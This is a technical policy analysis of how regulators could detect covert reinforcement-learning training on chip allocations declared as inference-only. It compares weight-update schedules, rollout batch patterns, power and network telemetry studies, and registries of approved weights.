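The table compares how often different activities would bring in new weights if they ran around the clock.

| Activity | New versions per day |
|---|---|
| RL, workers updated every 5-minute step | 288 |
| RL, workers updated every 8 steps | 36 |
| Cursor Tab | 12–16 |
| Cursor Composer | up to 5 |
| RL, workers updated every 64 steps | 4–5 |
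| Chatbot with a new release every three months | 0.01 |

Cursor updates Composer's weights on almost the same schedule as a covert run that updates every 64 steps, and better measurements wouldn't distinguish the two. Cursor's customers supply the prompts, its servers generate the rollouts, and the customers' reactions supply the scores. An alarm would correctly detect RL, but it's unclear whether the rule forbids it.

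Under the MIRI draft's broad definition of a training run, servers like Cursor's would be part of one. A narrower rule could forbid using an inference-only allocation this way but let the company train on saved feedback elsewhere and release updates less often. That would make the product harder to improve. Jackson and colleagues say such off-policy training would be harder and would increase the risk of pushing a behavior past the point where it helps.

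Exempting such products altogether would open a loophole. An operator could attach a small customer service to a large RL run, mix its own tasks in with the customers' requests, and explain every weight update as a product improvement. A better rule would allow retraining only if the operator declares it, gives inspectors access to the trainer, and counts the training toward any limit on computing. The rule would also have to specify how to count rollouts. Cursor would have generated most of its rollout text for customers anyway, so such text might count for less, but tasks that the operator adds for training should count in full.

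### How many alarms would be right?

RL is probably rare among inference-only allocations, so even a fairly accurate detector could produce mostly false alarms. Every number in the following example is an assumption.

In a hypothetical example, a regulator monitors 1,000 allocations, of which 10 secretly run RL. Its detector flags allocations with heavy weight traffic, which catches 90% of the RL runs but also 5% of the other allocations. It therefore flags 9 of the 10 RL runs and about 50 of the 990 others, so only 9 of the 59 flags, or about 15%, are correct. If the regulator switched off every flagged allocation, it would shut down about five lawful services for each RL run it stopped.

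Now suppose the regulator can identify weights. Of the 50 honest allocations, 38 only reload known models. Another five install an occasional new model, three receive new models often but at irregular times, and four test checkpoints or retrain a product on a regular schedule. Of the nine RL runs, one updates its workers fewer than five times a week. The regulator can then add conditions one at a time:

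| Condition for an alarm | RL runs flagged | Honest allocations flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy weight traffic | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| The weights are also new | 9 | 12 | 43% |
| At least five new versions a week | 8 | 7 | 53% |
| The new versions also arrive at regular intervals | 8 | 4 | 67% |

Identifying new weights gives the biggest improvement, removing 38 false alarms without missing any more RL runs. With all the conditions applied, the regulator has 12 cases to investigate instead of 59.

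Repeating the original traffic test wouldn't achieve the same thing, because many of the same honest allocations would fail again. A serverless platform that reloads hundreds of models on Monday will do so again on Tuesday, and the detector will flag it both times. If failures were independent, a 5% failure rate among honest allocations would mean that only 0.25% failed twice, or two or three allocations.

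The results also depend on how common cheating is. If only one allocation in 1,000 ran RL, with the same error rates, fewer than 2% of the traffic alarms would be correct. If an alarm required all the conditions to be met, about one in six would be correct. That might justify asking for more information, but not switching off the chips.

Regular timing is the easiest of these signs to disguise. A policy can learn from somewhat old rollouts, so an operator can deliver updates at random times with little harm to training. If four of the eight remaining RL runs did this, the strictest test would catch only the other four and would still flag the same four honest allocations. Without the timing condition, the test would catch all eight but raise three more false alarms. A regulator would do better to treat regular timing as a reason to inspect an allocation sooner, not as a requirement for an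 alarm.

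## Do batch shapes and request patterns distinguish rollouts from serving?

A monitor who sees new weights arriving at an inference-only allocation could next look at the requests being handled there. Rollouts often arrive in large groups, unlike chat messages, but they closely resemble other bulk work, such as offline jobs and benchmark runs, so request patterns alone are weak evidence. They become more useful when the monitor compares them with the timing of weight updates, because in RL each new policy version depends on a finished batch of rollouts.

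### How a server forms batches

An inference server handles each request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and caches the attention results. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Prefill keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but they are mostly idle during decode because the chip must read the weights from memory again for each new token.

Servers make decode efficient by generating tokens for many requests in the same pass. Suppose the 1 TB model occupies 16 Nvidia H800 chips, which together read about 54 TB of memory per second. If each pass reads all the weights, the server can make about 54 passes per second, so a single request would receive about 54 tokens per second. In a batch of 100 requests, each could still receive nearly 54, and the server would produce almost 5,400 in total. Adding requests helps less when the chips run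 short of computing power or of memory for the cached results.

Larger batches can also slow responses to individual customers. A new prompt may have to wait for space, and processing a long prompt can delay everyone else's next token. Chat providers therefore accept lower efficiency to keep response times short. According to *BatchGen* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the time that matters for bulk work is how long the whole batch takes to finish.

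Servers can also save work by reusing the cached results for a prefix, the opening text that a prompt shares with an earlier one. In a conversation, each new message normally arrives with everything said so far, so the server only needs to process the latest part.

### What a rollout batch looks like

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes how rollouts differ from customer requests. The trainer has a whole batch of tasks ready at the start and can send them in any order. Getting one answer quickly helps little if others hold up the batch. The same tasks may come up again in later steps, the weights change between steps, and the token probabilities must agree with the trainer's calculations.

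In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a typical batch shape to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 H800s. Each step had 128 prompts with eight rollouts per prompt, or 1,024 rollouts. Since the eight rollouts share a prompt, a server can process it once and reuse the result for the other seven. RL software often keeps such groups together. For example, the framework in *Miles v0.1* (2026) schedules, stores and discards whole groups, because training requires all of a prompt's rollouts at the same time.

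The 1,024 rollouts took very different amounts of time. Three quarters had no more than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached the 16,000-token limit. Chip use peaked near 80% and then fell to zero on one chip after another as the shorter rollouts finished. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports a similar measurement, in which the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. This idle tail occurs in synchronous RL because chips that finish early have to wait for the rest of the batch.

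Trainers often also ask for the probability of each generated token, which they use in the importance ratios. NVIDIA's *RL Implementation Guide* explains how to get these probabilities, the numeric token IDs and the experts used from Dynamo, the company's software for managing groups of inference servers. NVIDIA's *Dynamo v1.3.0* explains that this data lets trainers recalculate probabilities for exactly the tokens the server produced. Some Dynamo servers can also write the data directly to cloud storage, so a monitor who inspected only the replies would miss it.

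However, an ordinary customer can request token probabilities through the same standard field. A cheater can also avoid requesting them. *RL in the Wild* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a workflow in which the training software runs finished rollouts through the policy again before computing gradients, so the trainer can calculate the probabilities itself.

In agent tasks, chips can also be idle in the middle of a batch because an agent is waiting for a program to finish. In *RollArt*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software in sandboxes, isolated environments where the agent can run commands. A normal step took 366 seconds on average, of which text generation took 54%, training 23% and setting up the sandboxes 15%. When some sandboxes failed to start properly, the average rose to 513 seconds.

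### How customer traffic differs

Customer traffic rises and falls with people's daily routines, but there is no reason for rollouts to slow down at night. On the serverless platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, traffic was heaviest on weekday afternoons and evenings in UTC and lighter overnight and at weekends. *ServeGen* (2025) also found afternoon peaks and early-morning lows in production traffic.

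Short bursts are less informative because customers produce them too. Researchers measure burstiness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between requests by the average gap. Independent requests arriving at a steady average rate give a value of about 1, and most models in Nixon and colleagues' records had higher values. *FineServe* (2026) found that burstiness differs between kinds of models and persists from day to day.

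A synchronous rollout batch is an extreme case. If n requests arrive at the same instant and no more come until the next step, the value is

burstiness = √(n − 1)

regardless of the length of the step. For 1,024 rollouts it is about 32, which independent customers would be very unlikely to produce. But a company that submits a file of 1,024 documents every five minutes would produce the same value, and an operator could lower it by releasing the rollouts gradually.

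Prompt and answer lengths vary too much between tasks to identify RL:

| Workload | Average input, tokens | Average output, tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of customer traffic | 5,850 | 410 | Nixon and colleagues |
| RL on mathematics | 127 | 9,839 | Zhou and colleagues |
| RL on video understanding | 3,123 | 167 | Zhou and colleagues |
| RL on search tasks | Under 1,000 | 49 | Zhou and colleagues |

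The RL run on mathematics had about 78 output tokens for each input token, while the customer traffic had about 14 input tokens for each output token. A monitor who flagged long answers to short prompts would catch that run, but would miss the video and search runs. They would also flag some reasoning services, since customers of DeepSeek-R1 on the same platform received unusually long answers.

Agent rollouts are even closer to customer traffic. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured two runs in which 77% and 86% of the tokens were input, because the model had to read the growing history at every turn. On Nixon and colleagues' platform, input made up 93% of the tokens.

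Prefix reuse looks different in chat and in groups of rollouts, at least to a monitor with access to the servers. Nixon and colleagues found that most requests reused either almost none of their prompt or almost all of it, as expected when conversations start afresh or continue. Each prompt in a continuing conversation is longer than the one before, whereas the first prompts in a group of rollouts are identical. An agent rollout shows both patterns because it starts as one of several identical requests and then grows with each turn.

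### Lawful work that looks like rollouts

*BatchGen* is strong evidence that RL can't be identified from batch shape. Xu and colleagues built one system for offline jobs, synthetic data, benchmark runs, sampling many answers, and RL rollouts, because all of these involve finishing large batches of very uneven requests. In production data from DeepSeek-R1, the longest answer was 9.2 times the 95th-percentile length. Existing serving software lost roughly 10–70% of the performance its chips could have achieved because answer lengths were uneven.

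The idle tail can also occur without training. *APRIL* (2025) generated answers to three sets of problems without updating the model. More than half of the answers ended within a few thousand tokens, while a few ran almost to the token limit. Any company that ran the same problems through a reasoning model and waited for all the answers would see much the same pattern.

Benchmark runs also sample the same prompt repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues generated 16 rollouts per prompt in one of the training runs they examined, but 32 answers per question in one of their evaluations. A rule based on the number of samples per prompt would have ranked the evaluation as more likely to be RL than the training run.

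A service that generates many answers and returns the best one is even harder to distinguish from RL, because it also repeats prompts and scores the results. Its batches are usually smaller. Xu and colleagues give tens of answers as typical for this kind of sampling and thousands for RL. However, a busy service would run many small batches at once.

Large agent teams share the remaining features. Their agents may start together from the same instructions, wait for tools and work for hours. Labels in the server's logs may not help, because Dynamo can record session and trajectory IDs for ordinary agents too. NVIDIA's *Agent Tracing* also warns that these records are for measuring performance, not durable audit data.

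The table shows where each kind of work overlaps with rollouts. The entries are judgments based on how the jobs operate, not measurements.

| Feature | Offline job | Benchmark run | Best of many answers | Agent team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many requests start together | Yes | Yes | In small groups | Often |
| Several answers to one prompt | Sometimes | Often | Yes | Sometimes |
| Idle chips near the end | Yes | Yes | If the service is quiet | Sometimes |
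| Token probabilities | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Waits for tools | Rarely | In agent tests | Sometimes | Yes |
| New weights between batches | No | In checkpoint tests | No | No |

Cancelled requests may be a better clue than any of the first five. *RollPacker* avoids slow rollouts by starting 25% more prompts than it needs, with 25% more rollouts for each. With its settings, that means 1,600 rollouts, of which the trainer keeps the first 1,024 that complete its groups. The system stops the rest and saves the slow prompts for a later step. A customer with a batch of documents normally wants every answer, so hundreds of cancellations at the same moment would be unusual. But many RL systems don't cancel rollouts this way, and a cheater could let the extra ones finish.

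A constant batch size is a less reliable sign of rollouts than it seems. A prompt provides no training signal if its rollouts all pass or all fail, so some operators keep generating until they have enough groups with mixed results. *ROSE* measured one such run in which the number of rollouts in a step reached 5.7 times the batch size the user had set.

### How asynchronous RL fills the idle tail

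Asynchronous RL removes much of the idle time by starting new rollouts before the slow ones finish. *Scheduling Mixed RL Rollouts Beyond Prefix Locality* (2026) describes a design in which the trainer limits how many rollouts are in progress and how stale they may become. Whenever one finishes, another can start. Someone monitoring the cluster would see a fairly steady number of requests in progress all day, instead of a thousand requests at once followed by a long decline.

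*TAILROLL* (2026) notes that chips can still be idle while an asynchronous system collects a batch. It divides idle time into time lost because some chips received more work than others and time lost waiting for the longest answer. Waiting can also shift to the trainer. In *RollArt*, Gao and colleagues describe a production run on more than 3,000 chips in which the trainer spent up to 62% of a step waiting for enough rollouts.

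Even synchronous RL can have a much smaller tail. *RollPacker* put most of the slow prompts into every fifth step, which made the longest answers in the other four up to 8.9 times shorter. A monitor who relied on seeing an idle tail would miss many efficient runs.

Rollouts can also run on chips that serve paying customers. In *ROSE*, Gao and colleagues replayed a day of customer traffic on eight H800s, and the traffic used only 18.9% of the chips' computing capacity on average. Their system keeps the customers' model and the policy on the same chips, gives customer requests priority and uses the spare capacity for rollouts. Training was 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on a fixed set of chips, and customers' response times stayed within their targets.

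A cheater with a similar system would have real customers, a daily traffic cycle and normal response times. The rollouts would raise cluster use during quiet hours, but so would lawful overnight batch jobs. Requiring an operator to show real customer traffic would therefore not rule out RL.

### When a batch ends with new weights

Comparing batches with weight updates should distinguish rollouts from serving better than looking at either alone. No published study appears to have tested this, so the claim is based on reasoning about how the systems work.

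In synchronous RL, the workers finish a batch, load new weights and start another batch. Most genuine inference workloads lack part of that sequence. An offline job finishes a batch and continues with the same weights. A chatbot provider installs a new release while customers keep sending messages. A serverless platform may load a model just after a batch ends, but usually by coincidence.

If loads repeatedly coincide with the ends of batches, chance is an unlikely explanation. Suppose batches end every five minutes and the monitor counts any load within ten seconds of the end as a match. These 20-second windows cover one fifteenth of the time. A single match means little on a platform where, as Yu and colleagues found, the set of active models changes dozens of times an hour. But if the loads were independent of the batches, the chance of ten loads all matching would be about one in 600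 billion.

Checkpoint testing could still produce ten matches for a legitimate reason. A monitor could try to distinguish it from RL by checking whether a slow batch delays the next weight update. In RL it would, because the trainer needs the rollouts. If a sandbox failure stretched a step from 366 to 513 seconds, as in the *RollArt* averages, the next weights would arrive about two and a half minutes late. Checkpoints come from a training run elsewhere and should appear at that run's pace, however long the tests take.

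This comparison fails if the tester doesn't fetch the next checkpoint until the current test is over. In that case, when the trainer saved each checkpoint would be more informative than when the server loaded it, but the monitor would need a trustworthy record of the save times. An inspector with enough authority could also slow the chips for a few minutes and see whether the next version was late.

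The prompts can also help distinguish RL from checkpoint testing. A developer comparing checkpoints normally gives each one the same questions. In one large RL run that Zhou and colleagues examined, training ended before the model had gone through the whole dataset once, so it would have seen few prompts twice. Smaller runs may go through their tasks many times, but usually with a different selection in each step. The same prompts after each weight update therefore suggest testing, while a different set each time is more consistent with RL. The monitor could compare hashes of the prompts without reading them, if the hashes come from software the operator can't alter.

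Asynchronous RL makes the end of a batch harder to see, but the timing of updates can still depend on how many rollouts have finished. In *RollArt*, the system waits until it has enough finished rollouts for a batch, stops accepting new requests, loads the latest weights, then resumes and continues the unfinished rollouts. Some requests are always in progress, so the monitor would have to count how many finish between updates. With a batch size of 1,000, one update might come after five minutes and the next after nine, but each would follow about 1,000 completed rollouts. If updates ran on a fixed schedule, the time between them would stay the same while the number of completed requests varied.

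The count becomes unreliable if the operator discards many rollouts or the monitor sees only some of the workers. For agent tasks, the monitor must also group the many requests that belong to one rollout. Updates are easier to match with batches when they reach all the workers together. *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes these simultaneous updates as normal in asynchronous systems, but presents a system designed to avoid them. A monitor would have to look for the pattern on each machine in such a system separately.

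A cheater could weaken the link by holding each update for a random time before loading it. The cheater could also update the workers only every 64 steps, which would leave about five updates to examine in the 28-hour example. Batch timing would then add little evidence, but the changing prompts might still help rule out routine testing.

The comparison would also miss retrained products such as Cursor's, because their rollouts are spread over the day and new weights arrive while requests continue. Requiring batches to match updates would therefore prevent a false alarm if the rule allowed this retraining, but would miss a violation if the rule prohibited it.

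## What have tests of workload monitoring shown so far?

In three sets of experiments from 2026, monitors distinguished ordinary training from inference with high accuracy. None of the experiments included RL rollouts, and the detectors relied on operations that rollout workers don't perform. Weight updates should leave their own traces, most clearly in network traffic, but no published test appears to have checked whether a monitor could use them to recognize RL.

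### Three tests on ordinary training

Nvidia chips report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and data traffic through an interface called NVML. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of these counters once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centers. Their 1,404 runs consisted of 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. They split the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each window, including the average power, how much it varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. They then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to determine from these features whether the chip was training a model.

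In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, a random forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It missed 1.1% of the training windows and raised false alarms on 3.1% of the others. A regulator could not act on single windows, because a day has 2,880 of them and a chip that did no training would set off about 90 false alarms. Waiting for an alarm to persist would help if the errors are scattered, but not if the same permitted workloads keep causing them. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips in one server. They acknowledge that they did not test services with many simultaneous users, which would be the main lawful use of an inference-only allocation.

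In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a coil around the power cables of one H200 and recorded changes in the current 10 million times a second. They made 930 ordinary five-second recordings, 680 from 17 language models, each doing inference and three kinds of training, and 250 from 25 other programs. The classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second. The study used only one chip, so it is unclear how well the result would carry over to others.

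Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin measured network traffic in their experiments on bandwidth limits for MIRI. They connected two servers, each with two A100 chips. Training a model with 8 billion parameters sent an average of about 1 GB per second between the servers, roughly 100,000 times as much as the 10 kB per second that inference sent. Among the inference jobs, image generation came closest to training, with peaks of about 700 kB per second. A production service would use far more than four chips, and the traffic didn't come from real customers.

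### What the detectors respond to

Each detector depends on something that training adds to the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari emphasize the energy used by the backward pass, which roughly triples the arithmetic for each token. They argue that an operator can spread this energy use over time but can't avoid it without giving up the weight updates.

In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the optimizer update was the clearest sign of training. During the update the chip mostly reads and writes memory, so it draws less current than during the passes before and after, and the current fluctuates more slowly. The network test detects servers exchanging gradients to combine them, which they have to do in training but never do in inference.

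Rollout workers do none of this, so all three signs should be missing, but nobody appears to have tested the detectors on rollouts. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs consisted of supervised training, fine-tuning and disguised versions of these. Their inference runs covered text generation, image classification, speech recognition and image generation. RL rollouts appear in neither the main workload list nor the appendix catalog.

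Gargiulo and Kulp's list doesn't name any either. They add in an appendix that the inference recordings were forward passes over existing text "with no decoding". So the chip never generated an answer token by token, which is how rollout workers and chatbot servers spend most of their time. The 97% accuracy doesn't show how the classifier would label either one.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that RL combines a large amount of inference with a small amount of conventional training. They "leave a full analysis" of such methods "for future work" and warn that the mechanism "may not be effective" against them.

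The recordings would also have been too short to show a pattern of weight updates. Rahman and Tajdari's runs lasted less than three minutes on average, and the longest window they tried was two minutes. In the running example, new weights arrive only every five minutes even on the fastest schedule. A detector built from these recordings could at best learn to recognize a single update, not a series of them.

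### Power use in real RL runs

Measurements from real RL runs suggest that the energy argument can lead to the wrong conclusion. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) examined the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. During RL on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the rollout chips drew an estimated 600 watts each and the trainer chips only 130–220 watts. The trainer chips were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for rollouts.

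For the version of the model that follows instructions without long reasoning, the rollout and training pools ran for the same number of chip-hours. Generating the rollouts used 3,575 kWh and training on them used 768 kWh. Training does more arithmetic per token, but generation used more energy because producing text one token at a time is much less efficient than processing a finished text. A monitor that treated high power as a sign of training would flag the rollout workers for the wrong reason and miss the trainer.

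In a study of energy use that did not test a monitor, Morrison and colleagues call rollout generation "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". This supports the expectation that a classifier would label rollouts as inference, though it might not always do so. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses regular rises and falls in power, and some synchronous rollout workers could trigger it by accident because they alternate between full load and an idle tail.

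RL is easier to recognize when the trainer shares the monitored chip. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes two RL runs that each used a single GPU for both generation and training. Power readings every 15 seconds averaged 200–300 watts, with periodic spikes during backward passes. Readings at that interval were frequent enough to show the spikes, but the monitored chip would no longer produce them if the operator moved the trainer to another site.

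The closest existing data to what a monitor needs come from *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Sharma, Vegesna and Zhang, 2026), a study aimed at saving electricity. The researchers measured the energy use of every GPU at 200-millisecond intervals during synchronous and asynchronous RL at Nvidia. They treated weight transfer as a separate phase, and their main test runs lasted about 90 to 560 updates. They did not record an ordinary chatbot service for comparison or train a classifier, since their work required neither.

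Their results also show that power levels are not a stable signature. In the best case, lowering the chips' clock speeds cut the energy per training token by 28.2% and slowed the run by only 0.4%. An honest operator trying to save on electricity could therefore change the power pattern that a detector was trained on.

### Disguised training

Two of the studies also tested operators' attempts to disguise training as inference. Rahman and Tajdari built 20 families of disguise and tested the classifier on each family after training it on others. Average detection rates ranged from 43% to 100%, and were at least 90% for 15 of the 20 families. When the classifier was also trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every run that used that disguise.

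Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises, again training their classifier without the one under test. It caught three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that checks for the optimizer's dip in current raised the detection rate for the fourth to 98–100%. The disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

An operator who trains on separate chips could avoid that slowdown on the monitored chips, because they would have no training to disguise. High detection rates against hidden training are useful mainly because they would force the operator to train elsewhere and send the weight updates over a network.

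### What a power total can rule out

A regulator might hope to compare a facility's electricity use with the work its operator declares. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much undeclared computing could escape such a check. They write the energy that a meter measures as

E = r_d C_d + r_h C_h + E₀

Here C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy each kind of operation takes, and E₀ is overhead, such as the power an idle chip draws. The inspector measures only E.

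The difficulty is that r_d isn't fixed. On an A100, an operation in the declared 16-bit format took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. An inspector has to accept any total in that range as honest, so a declared job that happens to be cheap leaves room for hidden work. The cheapest hidden operations took 0.51 picojoules, and the overhead could vary by 41 watts. If declared work takes up a share h of the chip's capacity, these measurements give

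hidden work / capacity ≤ the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

Energy sets the first limit, and the time left on the chip sets the second. That time counts double because the hidden work can use a faster 8-bit format. The two limits are equal at h = 0.42, where hidden work could reach 1.16 times the chip's capacity in the declared format. In a demonstration, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of capacity.

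The limit falls to 0.66 if the hidden work has to use 16-bit arithmetic, which Kimpson and colleagues consider very likely for training a frontier model. Even with 8-bit arithmetic, the limit falls to 0.071 if the inspector can observe the chip's clock speed, rerun the declared work and assume that the hidden work resembles one of two computations the researchers measured. It falls to 0.059 if the inspector can also assume that the overhead is that of a chip already in use, rather than one that has yet to start work. However, the researchers say that no inspector can reliably observe the clock speed today.

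The tests measured how much computing took place, not which kind. That amount is less useful for detecting rollouts than for detecting a hidden trainer, because the operator can declare every rollout token as inference, which leaves no energy use unexplained. The energy used by a trainer on the same chips would be harder to account for. The energy total alone couldn't rule out a trainer, but a detector that examines how power changes over time might still find one.

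### Where a weight update should be visible

In the network test, a server loaded its model before starting inference, which is similar to a weight update, and traffic rose well above the proposed limit of 1 MB per second. None of the studies tested whether a monitor could recognize a weight update on a rollout worker, so the rest of this comparison is inferred from how the systems work.

**Network counters** should be the best channel. They keep a running total of bytes, so a monitor that reads them every 15 seconds, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin did, counts all the traffic, even from a transfer that lasts one second. One of their alarms goes off when traffic exceeds 2 GB in an hour. A single 20 GB update would trigger it, but so would loading almost any large model for customers. The smallest adapters would not trigger it if the operator sent them rarely enough.

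**Chip bus counters** record data moving between a chip and the rest of its server over a connection called PCIe. In MIRI's servers, this connection carried about 32 GB per second. If the 1 TB model in the running example is spread over 16 chips, each chip's share of a full update is 62.5 GB. That takes about two seconds to transfer, so one reading a second should catch it. Each chip's share of a 20 GB sparse delta is 1.25 GB, which takes about 0.04 seconds. Because NVML reports PCIe traffic as a rate, not a running total, readings a second apart would miss about 96% of such transfers.

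The delta would be easier to detect if the server rebuilt the whole model in its own memory and copied all of it to the chips. It would be harder to detect if the weights reached a chip over NVLink, the direct connection between Nvidia chips, because the PCIe counter doesn't measure that traffic. A server that swaps between customers' models also produces heavy PCIe traffic. Gargiulo and Kulp's 25 non-AI programs include a loop that copies data from the server to the chip, perhaps the closest match to a weight update in their public dataset.

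**Power** should fall when the workers stop generating to load new weights. To be fairly sure of catching a pause, a monitor needs to take at least two readings in the time the pause lasts. Sharma and colleagues took readings every 200 milliseconds, which would easily catch the pauses of 15–18 seconds in Yao and He's run and 3.9 seconds in Prime Intellect's. Readings at that rate would miss the pauses of 1–10 milliseconds in PipelineRL, which would need hundreds or thousands of readings a second.

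A dip in power draw alone is weak evidence of a weight update, since a server may have run out of requests. A dip followed by a burst of work would be stronger evidence, because workers that recompute their cached attention results after an update should briefly draw more power. One of the schedules that Sharma and colleagues tested includes this recomputation.

**Memory use** would usually not reveal weight updates, however often it is read, because the new weights overwrite old ones of the same size. It might rise slightly if the software allocates a new temporary buffer for each update. Steady memory use could still be useful alongside the other channels. Switching to a customer's model of a different size may change a server's memory use, whereas an RL update brings in data without changing the total. Software that reserves a fixed block of memory for all its models would hide this difference.

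Server logs could record the time and version number of each weight update. They don't require measurements at a particular rate, but they are reliable only if the operator is honest.

| Channel | Is a weight update visible? | Time between readings | Could the operator falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network counters | Yes, except for the smallest updates | 15 seconds | Yes on its own servers; much harder on a switch the verifier controls |
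| Chip bus counters | Full updates yes, sparse deltas often not | 1 second for full updates, about 0.02 seconds for deltas | Yes, without protected hardware |
| Power | As a pause, which can have other causes | Half the length of the pause | Yes for the chip's own readings; much harder for an outside meter |
| Memory use | Rarely | Any | Yes, without protected hardware |
| Server logs | Yes, if the software records updates | Not applicable | Yes |

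### Who controls the measurements

How easily an operator can falsify a reading depends on who owns the machines. A customer who rents chips from a cloud company normally controls the programs on them but not the underlying system, so the cloud company can read the counters itself, and Rahman and Tajdari's results apply fairly directly. Those readings would be enough for the company to enforce an inference-only allocation against a customer, provided that the company itself is honest.

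An operator that owns the data center could change the readings before an inspector gets them. Rahman and Tajdari say that their method would then need three protections. The monitoring program must read the counters through a path that the operator can't alter, the chip must sign the readings so that nobody can replace them on the way, and the inspector must be able to confirm that the monitoring program is the approved one. Kimpson and colleagues say that the tamper-resistant readings and verified monitoring software such methods require don't yet exist. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their own software-only network monitor as "trivially spoofable".

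Sensors outside the machine avoid this problem but have to be physically secure. Gargiulo and Kulp expect their probe to require access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. A network monitor also has to cover every cable into the building, because an operator could leave the counters on the declared links untouched and bring new weights in over a link that the inspector doesn't know about.

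Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for measurements that could work even if neither the server nor the chip can be trusted. An inspector sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. The puzzles need GPU hardware that ordinary processors lack, which makes them harder to solve elsewhere. A slow answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else. On a T4, an older Nvidia chip, answers took longer when the chip was also running a language model, and a 7-billion-parameter model delayed them more than a 1-billion-parameter one.

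In another of their tests, the inspector stores random data in the chip's memory and later asks for a calculation on it. If the operator has moved it out to make room for something else, the chip must fetch the data over a slower connection and returns the result late.

Both tests measure only how much of the chip is in use, so they would not distinguish rollouts from chat. They would also be poor at detecting weight updates. The inspector sends the memory challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes, or one a minute on average. If an update stops the chip for four seconds, a challenge would arrive during about one update in 15, and any delay would look as if the chip were briefly busy. The memory test would not detect new weights that replace old ones of the same size.

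Inspectors could make more practical use of imperfect measurements by comparing them with one another. If an operator deleted a weight update from its log, it would still have to explain why a switch under the inspector's control recorded 20 GB arriving at that time. The switch's record would not identify the data, so the operator could claim that a customer uploaded it, but the inspector would then have a specific claim to check.

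### The missing experiment

The missing test would run the same model on the same machines in four ways: serving customers, processing a large batch of requests, generating rollouts for synchronous RL, and generating rollouts for asynchronous RL. The trainer would have to be outside the monitored group, or the detector could succeed by recognizing backward passes. The batch job should use the same prompts as the RL runs, so that the detector can't rely on typical prompt or answer lengths.

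The honest serving runs should also include weight loads, such as those from new releases, restarts, customers' adapters and checkpoint tests. If only the RL runs loaded weights, a detector could score perfectly by flagging every load, but it would then raise false alarms on a real platform that swaps models all day. One useful control would be a batch job that reloads its existing weights on the same schedule as an RL run, which would test whether the detector can distinguish training from repeated weight loads.

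The researchers would record network traffic, bus traffic, power and memory use at the same time, and use accurate server logs to mark when each update happened. They would repeat the RL runs with full updates, sparse deltas and adapters, and vary the interval between updates. This would show which measurement first fails to detect updates as they become smaller and less frequent.

The final test should use systems that are new to the detector. Runs that use the same RL software share traits such as pause length and the size of the pieces in each transfer, so a detector may learn to recognize the software instead of RL training. Rahman and Tajdari held out whole GPU models for a similar reason, and Gargiulo and Kulp held out language models. A test of RL detection would also need to hold out serving programs, RL frameworks and ways of delivering weights.

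Tests should also count false alarms per allocation instead of accuracy per window. If a detector raises no false alarms in n independent honest runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% of honest allocations would trigger an alarm therefore takes about 300 such runs without a false alarm.

Collecting 300 honest runs is practical when updates come every five minutes. A one-hour run contains 12 updates, so 300 honest runs of the same length would take 300 hours on one cluster, and less on several. When updates come every 5.3 hours, observing 12 takes about 64 hours, and 300 honest runs of that length would occupy one cluster for more than two years. Researchers could realistically test such slow schedules only with records from companies that already serve models, and those records would have to include when each server loaded new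 weights.

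## Would rules on which weights may be loaded work better than watching how often they change?

A regulator could avoid much of this testing by requiring that an inference-only allocation load only weights the operator has registered in advance. Even a single unregistered update would then be a breach, however small or infrequent such updates were. The rule would cover slow, compressed updates that a monitor might never notice by counting. But inspectors would need equipment to enforce it, and engineers have so far tested only parts of that equipment, mostly at small scale.

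### What a list of approved weights changes

If an operator updated the rollout workers every 256 steps, or about once every 21 hours, a monitor would see only one new version arrive in a 28-hour run. That version could equally be a chatbot company's latest release. A single registration check would tell the two apart if the company had registered its release and the RL operator had not registered the new policy.

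A list would also prevent most false alarms. In the earlier example, 38 of the 50 honest allocations with heavy weight traffic only reloaded known models, so all 38 would pass. The other 12 would have to register their new models before loading them, so honest operators would do some paperwork but face fewer investigations.

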